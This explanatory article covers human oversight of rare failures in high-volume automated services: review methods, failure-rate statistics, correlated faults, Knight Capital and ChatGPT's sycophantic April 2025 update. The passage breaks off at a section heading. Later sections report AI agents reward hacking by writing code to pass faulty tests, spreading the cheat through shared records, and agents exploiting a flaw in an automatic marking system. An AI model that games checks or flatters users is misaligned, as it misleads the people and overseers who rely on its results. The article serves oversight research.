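# Human oversight of rare failures in high-volume automated systems

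## What oversight of an automated service consists of

Human oversight of an automated system means that people watch what the system does, judge whether it is working properly, and step in when it is not. Banks, hospitals, social networks and benefit offices all depend on some form of it, because software now makes decisions there that clerks and doctors used to make. Oversight is hardest to arrange when failures are rare and the system is used very heavily. Suppose people use a service 1 billion times a day and it fails once in every million uses, a lower failure rate than most human institutions achieve. It still fails about 1,000 times a day, and many of those failures hurt someone, such as a shopper whose payment is declined or a patient who gets the wrong medicine.

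This invented service is called the example service below. Before a person could do anything about its 1,000 daily failures, somebody would have to find them among the 999,999,000 uses that went well, and early enough for it to matter.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The share of uses in which the system produces a defined bad result | One wrong decision per million uses, or 0.0001% |
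| Volume | The number of uses in a stated period | 1 billion uses a day |
| Expected count | Volume multiplied by failure rate | 1 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day |
| Severity | How much harm one failure does | A card declined in error costs a shopper a few minutes; a missed tumour can cost a life |
| False alarm rate | The share of harmless cases that a detector flags | A fraud filter stops 2 of every 1,000 honest payments: 0.2% |
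| Miss rate | The share of harmful cases that a detector or a reviewer lets through | A clerk passes 3 of 10 forged documents: 30% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful | A filter flags 50 documents and 5 are forged: 10% |

The word "defined" in the first row matters because an operator who counts only the failures that customers complain about will report a lower rate than one who counts every wrong decision, for the same service on the same day. The expected count also leaves out severity. A thousand failures may be a thousand small annoyances, or 999 annoyances and a death. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from psychology, law and computer science, therefore judges oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

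False alarm rate, miss rate and precision are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different total. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that are not flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A filter with a very low false alarm rate can still have poor precision if harmful cases are rare enough.

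Lowering a detector's miss rate usually means accepting more false alarms, and which error is worse depends on the field. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy authority, contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment with a clinic that overlooks a breast cancer. The blocked payment annoys a customer, but the missed cancer could kill the patient. For online speech, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that the questions worth asking are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer.

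### Six points at which a person can act

In January 2026, the state of Utah began to let software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). A chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history. If the software determines that a renewal is appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, the pharmacist fills it, and the patient takes the drug. A person can act at several points in this process, and at others after it has ended.

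The earliest form of oversight is prior review, in which a person approves a decision before it takes effect. In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescription-renewal software, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software may prescribe alone, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. The doctor sees the individual case and the software's recommendation, has as long as the patient can wait for a refill, and can stop a bad prescription before the patient takes it. The checks also measure the software's performance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended over the first five months, though the sample was small and the doctors were Doctronic's own.

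The labour required rules out prior review for the example service. At 30 seconds a case, reviewing a billion cases would take about 8.3 million hours, a day's work for more than a million people, to catch 1,000 failures. An operator could try it with fewer reviewers and less time per case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the likely result as "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work at all.

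Exception review reduces the work by showing people only the cases that a filter has flagged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on software that writes programs with little supervision, describes the usual division of work, in which automated monitors inspect everything and people receive the selected cases. The reviewer sees a single case and possibly the reason for the flag. Holding the case until the reviewer has decided leaves time to prevent the harm, but letting it through and queuing it for later review may not. In either design, the harmful cases that the filter misses take effect without human review.

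Oversight also depends on which cases the filter sends to a person. When Doctronic's software refuses a renewal, the patient can get a free video consultation with a doctor, who can correct a wrong refusal. A wrong approval, which is probably the more dangerous mistake, does not lead to that consultation. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations, since many have no mechanism for doing so and cannot reliably assess their own limits.

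In live monitoring, by contrast, a person watches the traffic as a whole, through error counts, complaint volumes and alarms that sound when a figure leaves its normal range, and can stop the service. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal. Stopping prevents harm only in later cases, so any delay lets more failures through. The example service handles about 11,600 uses a second. If a faulty update raised its failure rate to one in a thousand, a supervisor who hesitated for five minutes would let through about 3,500 failures. The service's ordinary rate of one failure every minute and a half would barely show on the dashboard, and a supervisor who stopped the service for it would have to stop it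 permanently, because those failures are part of normal operation.

In audit sampling, a person checks a random or weighted sample of past decisions, reading the record of each case days or weeks later and taking as long as the budget allows. Utah's pilot moves to this method after the first 250 renewals in a drug class, with a random sample of about 10%. The EDPS's checklist gives the same figure as an example. The check usually comes too late to help the person in the sampled case, and the EDPS adds that errors affecting people outside the sample may never be noticed. Audits help later cases by improving the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors reviewed the logs of students' chats with an AI, expects such delayed review to become more common because it scales.

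Very rare failures are hard to catch with this method as well. A 10% sample of the example service would be 100 million cases a day. A more manageable random sample of 10,000 a day would contain a failure only about one day in a hundred. The EDPS therefore advises sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

An appeal begins with the person affected, and some laws oblige operators to offer human review. The reviewer sees the original case and that person's account of it, which the system may never have had. Appeals reach only the failures that people notice and bother to contest, and the EDPS points out that people may not know that a machine decided their case. Weeks may have passed before the review. Some harms can still be reversed by then (a platform can restore an account, an insurer can pay a claim), but others can only be compensated. *Utah approves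 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved a second pilot, in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions with three stages of physician review. The contract behind it, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs.

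The last form of oversight is investigation after an incident. Investigators have months and can examine the whole system, including its logs, design documents, alarm thresholds, staffing and training. It is too late to prevent the harm that prompted the inquiry, but they can prevent a repeat if they look beyond the last person who handled the case. If a controller misses an alert, the EDPS would have them ask why the system let so many alerts pile up, rather than why the controller failed to prevent the incident. If one fault causes 300 of the example service's 1,000 daily failures, a single successful inquiry prevents 300 failures a day, more than any plausible number of case reviewers could.

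### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight often sort these arrangements by whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. People use the phrase loosely because it comes from several fields.

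*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human oversight by whether the process would produce a decision if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is in the loop and works like a gate. If it would, but the human can prevent, change or override the decision, the human is on the loop and works like a switch. If the reviewer falls asleep, cases pile up behind a gate, whereas with a switch every decision goes through, including the bad ones. Software that waits for approval puts the reviewer in the loop, and software that allows ten seconds for a veto puts the reviewer on the loop, though the two may look almost identical on the reviewer's screen.

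Prior review therefore puts a person in the loop, while live monitoring puts a person on the loop. Exception review does some of each, because a reviewer must approve the cases that the filter holds back, but the rest take effect without approval. Audit sampling is on the loop with a delay, since the auditor can change later decisions but not the one under review. Baum and Laux define delay by whether a person can still intervene before the decision takes effect, not by how much time has passed. An auditor who reads the morning's prescriptions at noon, before the pharmacy fills them, can still protect those patients.

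Engineers tend to treat the gate as a stage that a new system passes through. Almost all the practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describe a human in the loop as today's default, and many expect a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. Utah's pilot includes this move in its schedule. The move may not weaken protection. A reviewer in the loop who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking protects nobody, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor on the loop can do better.

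### Reviewing cases and overseeing the system

Oversight can also be divided into case review and system oversight. In case review, a person checks whether one decision was right and corrects it if not. In system oversight, a person checks whether the service as a whole fails too often, too badly, or too often for some group of people, and changes the service if it does. Prior review, exception review and appeals are mainly case review. Live monitoring, investigation and audit sampling are mainly system oversight, although auditors read single cases to do it.

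Gaube and colleagues illustrate two layers of oversight in a radiology department. A radiologist who spots an error in an AI-written report corrects it for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks at the pattern of errors across patients. Based on that evidence, a committee may restrict the software to certain groups, or the clinical lead may suspend it for some conditions. They treat compliance, where officers enforce regulations and contracts, as a separate layer.

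Some system oversight happens before any case arrives. Emergency braking in a car happens too fast for a human to correct, but a human can set its sensitivity beforehand and adjust it based on the results. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight, and suggest that it may remain workable where systems act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to react.

People asked to oversee a machine tend to start by checking individual cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 student answers. Many participants went through the answers one by one, which allowed less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches that began with the AI grader's performance, such as working out where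 it was strong or weak, or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and designed to improve screen design, so they do not show how many errors each approach would catch.

Douek's *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) criticises the habit of treating a social network as a sort of court that owes each user a fair hearing about each post. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter most come earlier, in the design of the rules and the software. The criticism applies well beyond social networks. An operator could decide every appeal correctly and still make the same mistake every day because nobody counts the appeals.

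This does not mean that system oversight can replace case review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, notes that technical teams may judge a system by its statistics across a population, while the people who use its results look at individual outcomes. Both views have merit. If engineers halve the example service's failure rate, they spare 500 people a day without reviewing any cases, but the other 500 still need someone to catch the decision in time or correct it on appeal.

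## How a small failure rate becomes a large number of harms

### The expected count

If a system is used N times and the failure rate is p, the expected number of failures is Np (1,000 a day for the example service). Each use contributes p failures on average, and the expected total is the sum of these averages, so the formula holds even when failures are not independent. If some uses are riskier than others, p is the average risk.

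The chance of at least one failure takes a stronger assumption, that uses fail independently of each other. A single use succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718, so the answer depends on the expected count and hardly at all on N or p separately. With p at one in a million:

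| Uses | Expected count | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

A one-in-a-million failure has a 37% chance of not occurring in a million uses, and a trial of 100,000 uses would most likely not reveal it. This is one reason p is hard to estimate before launch. After launch, the example service handles 3 million uses in a little over four minutes.

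N can count tasks or actions instead of people. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent's language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can go well many times and then badly. The paper points out that with more than a billion people running agents continuously, even a failure probability of one in a billion can produce many failures. Each task may also contain many chances to fail. If an agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a task, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about one task in 1,000 goes wrong. A developer who quotes the rate per action will therefore give a much lower figure than a customer who counts failed tasks.

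### One person's risk

If the billion daily uses come from 100 million people who each use the service 10 times a day, a user's chance of encountering a failure on a given day is about 1 in 100,000. The chance rises to about 1 in 270 over a year, or 3,650 uses, and to about 1 in 6 over 50 years. Few people will use one piece of software for that long, but many will spend decades with automated systems assessing their payments, medical scans and job applications, and the risks from all of these systems add up in the same way.

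If every use is equally risky, the service's 365,000 failures in a single year would affect about 364,000 different people, fewer than 700 of them more than once. The failure rate and the expected number of failures would be the same if all the failures fell on the 1% of users whose surnames the software tends to misread. In that case, one in 10,000 of their uses would fail, and about 31% of these users would experience at least one failure within the year, while the other 99 million people would experience none.

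### From people in distress to people harmed

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Some people show both kinds of sign, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

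The service has since grown. CTV News reports that it had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and, later, more than 1 billion active users. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same shares would amount to 1.8 million and 840,000 people. The shares may have changed, however, since new users may differ from earlier ones. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

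These numbers are prevalences, so the 1.2 million includes suicidal users who got a careful reply and the number of a crisis line as well as those who got a terrible reply. The numbers also don't imply that ChatGPT caused the distress, which exists in any population of that size.

To get from prevalence to harm takes more factors. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure turns into harm, and the average severity of the harm. Their split assumes that harm can follow only from a failure. For a chatbot that fails only some of the people in distress, prevalence has to come in first:

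expected number of people harmed = users × prevalence × share who get a bad reply × chance that a bad reply causes harm

OpenAI has published estimates of the first two factors, but for bad replies it gives only relative changes. For example, it estimates that replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully comply with its guidelines fell by 65% after its safeguards and model update. A 65% cut could take the share of bad replies from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The last factor, how often a bad reply leads to harm, is even harder to estimate. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counts an event as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's actions and the harm, and that link may be very hard to establish for a person who was already suicidal. Uncertainty about the share of bad replies multiplies uncertainty about the share that cause harm. If 1% of the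 1.2 million people got a bad reply and 1% of those came to harm as a result, the count would be 120 people a week. If both shares were 10%, it would be 12,000.

Error rates from OpenAI's tests can't be used to estimate how many people receive bad replies, because OpenAI selected difficult conversations that were likely to provoke them and says the resulting rates do not represent average traffic. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would give 108,000. The same calculation gives an even stranger result for the previous version of the model, which complied in only 27% of the difficult conversations on severe mental health symptoms. It would imply that the model mishandled some 400,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania every week.

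Even what counts as a bad reply is uncertain here, because clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### Google's search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above many search results. A New York Times article, also published in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the start-up Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and the article concludes that the company gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.

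Other outlets derived different counts from the same test. TechSpot reported 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. The counts differ mainly in N, the number of searches that show a summary. TechSpot's number follows if every search shows a summary and one in ten summaries is wrong, while Chandler's equals 9% of half of all searches.

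In the best available measurement, a summary appeared for 13.7% of trending Google queries, which matches neither share. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 such queries from a US location in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

| Basis for the share | Searches that show a summary | Error rate | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 57 million |
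| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic, though trending queries are not a random sample of what people type. Summaries appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, so the true volume depends heavily on how often people phrase their searches as questions.

The 9% figure is also uncertain. Chance would move it by less than one percentage point either way in a test of this size, but a larger concern is that the questions may not resemble real searches. Google says they do not, and that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers. Oumi also used its own AI to check the summaries, and that AI can make mistakes.

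The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Oumi found that 56% of the correct summaries in February linked to pages that did not fully support them. Counting those summaries as failures too raises the rate from 9% to about 60%. Xu and colleagues split summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Most of the unsupported claims were missing from the page text that the researchers could retrieve, and may still be true. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%.

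### What a raw count leaves out

A raw count of failures leaves out severity, so a wrong opening year for the Bob Marley museum (one of the errors in Oumi's test) counts as much as a wrong answer about chest pain. Suppose 999 of the example service's daily failures cost $10 each and one costs $10 million. The $10 million failure makes up 99.9% of the loss, and halving the number of minor failures would save about $5,000 a day.

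Failures may also be most severe where users are least able to protect themselves. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and compared the summaries with marking guides written by physicians. Where a guide named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. Summaries cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, against 6.4% of low-risk ones. The researchers assigned the risk levels themselves, an AI model did the marking, and the questions averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search. The 22.2% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many health searches worldwide return such claims, or how many people were harmed.

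A count of failures also needs a comparison. If the alternative to a service would fail at rate q, the service adds N(p − q) failures, which is negative when the alternative fails more often. Suppose that clerks doing the example service's work would make one mistake in 10,000 cases. They would make 100,000 mistakes a day, 99,000 more than the service does. Whether doing better than people is good enough is a separate and partly moral question. The comparison can also be with no service at all. Without ChatGPT, a person in distress might have called a friend or a crisis line, or talked to nobody.

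For search summaries, that comparison is missing. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test did not cover whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain plenty of errors. The evidence on the quality of the summaries' sources conflicts. In health, Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in summaries scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. Xu and colleagues, who covered 19 topics and rated whole websites, found the cited sites more credible than the rest of the first page. Both results could be right for the questions each study used. Better sources would not necessarily mean fewer wrong answers, because Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well a summary's sources supported it and how accurate it was.

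Even when an automated service compares favourably with human clerks, it can shift harm from one group to another. The 1,000 people whom the example service fails each day may not be the people the clerks would have failed. TSPA, an association for people who enforce the rules of online platforms, describes several ways in which automated errors fall more heavily on particular groups. Language software tends to work best in English. Filters can also remove posts that discuss hate speech by mistake, because such posts share much of its vocabulary. The people whom hate speech targets discuss it more than most, so they are more likely to lose posts this way. People also differ in how often they encounter automated output. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more AI summaries because they tend to type full questions.

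An operator can discover such patterns only by recording who was affected. Public collections of incidents are a poor substitute for these records. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 cases, relies on news reports, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that attract attention. It may omit many small harms to people whom journalists rarely write about.

### Failures that share a cause

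If a system makes N decisions a day and each fails with probability p, it averages Np failures a day. The daily number varies more around that average when failures are correlated, which happens when they share a cause.

If each use scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, the score's variance, a measure of its spread, is p(1 − p). If uses are independent, the variances add up to Np(1 − p). The square root of this total is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the number of failures from its average. For the example service, it is about 32 failures, so almost every day would bring between 900 and 1,100, and a manager could hire staff accordingly.

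Now suppose that any two uses have a correlation of ρ. Each use forms a pair with N − 1 others, and these pairs add to the variance, which becomes

Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Because ρ is multiplied by N − 1, a correlation too small to notice in a small service can account for most of the variance in a large one. If ρ is one in a million, the chance that a given use fails rises from one in a million to two in a million once we know that another use failed that day. Nobody could spot that by comparing cases. But (N − 1)ρ is about 1,000, so although the expected count is still 1,000, the variance grows about a thousandfold and the standard deviation rises from about 32 to about 1,000.

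Very different histories fit those two numbers. The service might have no failures on half of all days and 2,000 on the other half. Or it might have about 900 failures on 99 days and about 11,000 on the hundredth, when a manager who had staffed the review team based on the previous three months would have far too few reviewers. The formula for the chance of at least one failure also gives the wrong answer for the first history. It assumes that failures are independent, which would make a day without failures practically impossible, but half the days in that history have none.

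Using a single ρ for all pairs is a simplification, because real failures cluster by software version, language, supplier or place. Correlation has one advantage for supervisors. A burst of 11,000 failures will probably show on a dashboard, and one repair may stop all of it if someone makes the repair in time.

### Knight Capital and the April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that the SEC, the US markets regulator, issued after its investigation. A few days earlier, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on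 an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, without retesting the function. When orders with the switch on reached the eighth server, the old function kept buying and selling without limit. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order.

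Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, lagged when volumes were high, and could not stop the orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. While the orders continued, the technical team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

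The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Srivastava and Sah use the case to compare better testing with faster human intervention, and estimate that either would have cut the expected loss by more than 80%. That estimate rests on assumed inputs, including a 98% chance that a Knight installation would fail, which they infer from this one disaster. A single event cannot establish that rate. The case is much better evidence about the value of speed. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so a rule that automatically stopped the server when it sent out far more shares than customers had ordered would have saved more than any number of people reading trades.

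Shared faults in other services do less damage per case but may reach more people. TSPA reports that in March 2021, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis". A human moderator might have made that mistake once or twice, but an automated system repeated it for everyone who mentioned the city.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a subtler shared fault into ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of the service. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

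OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

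OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Digital Watch reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March, so even a few days' exposure may have affected a very large number of conversations. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people were harmed. An estimate may not be possible, because the fault was a general tendency to flatter, and a single flattering reply can look harmless. Reviewers who check individual cases are likely to miss such a fault for the same reason, and the testers who noticed it had spent a long time using the model. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

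### Failures that spread

In each of the Knight and ChatGPT cases, a single fault caused all the failures. Failures can also cause one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong. The agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

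When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained, and a single accepted cheat raised the same model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. This controlled experiment is better evidence that seeing an accepted cheat caused the increase.

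Vaid then linked agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

These results cast doubt on the usual assumption in exception review that a reviewer who stops a bad case has dealt with it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected work would have stopped the spread.

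It is uncertain how far this carries over to deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, they all followed the rule.

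Something similar has also happened without any planting. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They started at 11:18 and had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15, when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic marking system. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems had been marked as solved. An auditor who checked every answer at noon would have found no cheating, but by 12:45 nearly half of the answers were suspect.

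## Measuring failures too rare to appear in tests

### The rule of three

A developer who runs a service n times before launch, checks every result and finds no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, at a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even complications in their series of keyhole operations.

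To show with 95% confidence that the example service fails no more than once in a million uses, its developer needs 3 million trials without a failure, and someone has to check each result. At 30 seconds each, the checking takes 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. A service that fails exactly once in a million uses would pass this test only 5% of the time, and even one that fails a tenth as often would pass only 74% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials to give the same confidence.

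The rule of three gives a pessimistic figure, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. Suppose each use passes through ten components, and each component has had n clean trials. The chance that all ten tests come out clean depends only on the sum of the ten failure rates, so the correct limit for that sum is 3/n. Adding the ten separate limits of 3/n would give 30/n.

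Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then, though the project, now called Waymo, has since driven far more. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to show the same for injuries.

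### From a limit to an estimate

An upper limit on the failure rate may not answer the developer's question. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a language model to avoid a security mistake when writing code that compares secret tokens. In 2,000 runs before the training and 2,000 after it, the model would typically make no mistakes. That result would put both rates at no more than about 0.15%, but would not show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that it had.

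The number of trials needed to measure a failure rate depends on the desired standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For n independent trials with a true failure rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, a standard error of ε therefore requires about p/ε² trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a standard error of 1 in a million, which requires about 10 million trials.

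Those trials would contain about 100 failures. A count of 100 has a standard error of about 10, or 10%, so 100 failures give the same relative precision at any low failure rate. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate the death rate for cars to within 20% with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to show that the rate is no higher | Trials needed for a standard error of about 10% |
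|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion miles |

The 8.8 billion miles would take the fleet of 100 cars about 400 years.

### Importance sampling

Developers can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer trials by using importance sampling, which means testing risky cases more often than they occur in real use and then correcting for the difference. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to the example service contains a date in an unusual format, and the software fails on 1 in 1,000 of those requests and never on any others. The overall failure rate is one in a million, but the developer does not know this yet.

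1. The developer tests 20,000 requests, of which half contain an unusual date.
2. The software fails about 10 times, always on an unusual date.
3. Each failure gets a weight, which is the share of such requests in real use divided by their share in the test: 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
4. The weighted count is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. Dividing it by the 20,000 trials gives one in a million.

A developer who tested requests at random would need about 10 million trials to observe 10 failures.

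The method can also give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the software also fails on one in a million ordinary requests, which doubles the true rate. There is a 99% chance that the 10,000 ordinary requests in the test contain no such failure, and the estimate is then about half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, one ordinary failure appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000, about 50 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but most developers will run the test only once.

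The developer in this example also knew in advance that unusual dates were risky. Kim and colleagues used a program that finds the risky inputs itself. They varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The program starts with random versions, shifts towards the values that appear in failures, and repeats this ten times. It keeps some random versions so that it still samples the rest.

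This works because failures cluster around particular values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one OpenAI model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. For two other models, on other problems, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. Developers can also repair faults like these directly, for example by training the model on the values that cause the failures.

In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. No other combination of model and problem reduced the number of runs by more than a factor of about 17. Many reduced it only by a factor of two or three, and one barely reduced it at all. The 156-fold reduction also depended on having the model answer each question 16 times and counting the majority answer, which filters out random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With four answers per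 question, the reduction for the same model and problem almost disappeared.

The measurements nevertheless revealed differences that an ordinary test would miss. On one problem, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%, a 2.4-fold difference. In a test of 1,000 questions, either model would most likely make one mistake or none. Over a billion uses, the first would fail 254,000 times and the second 614,000 times. The models were small and the problems simple, so the savings may differ for a large model doing varied work.

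### Making a model fail more often

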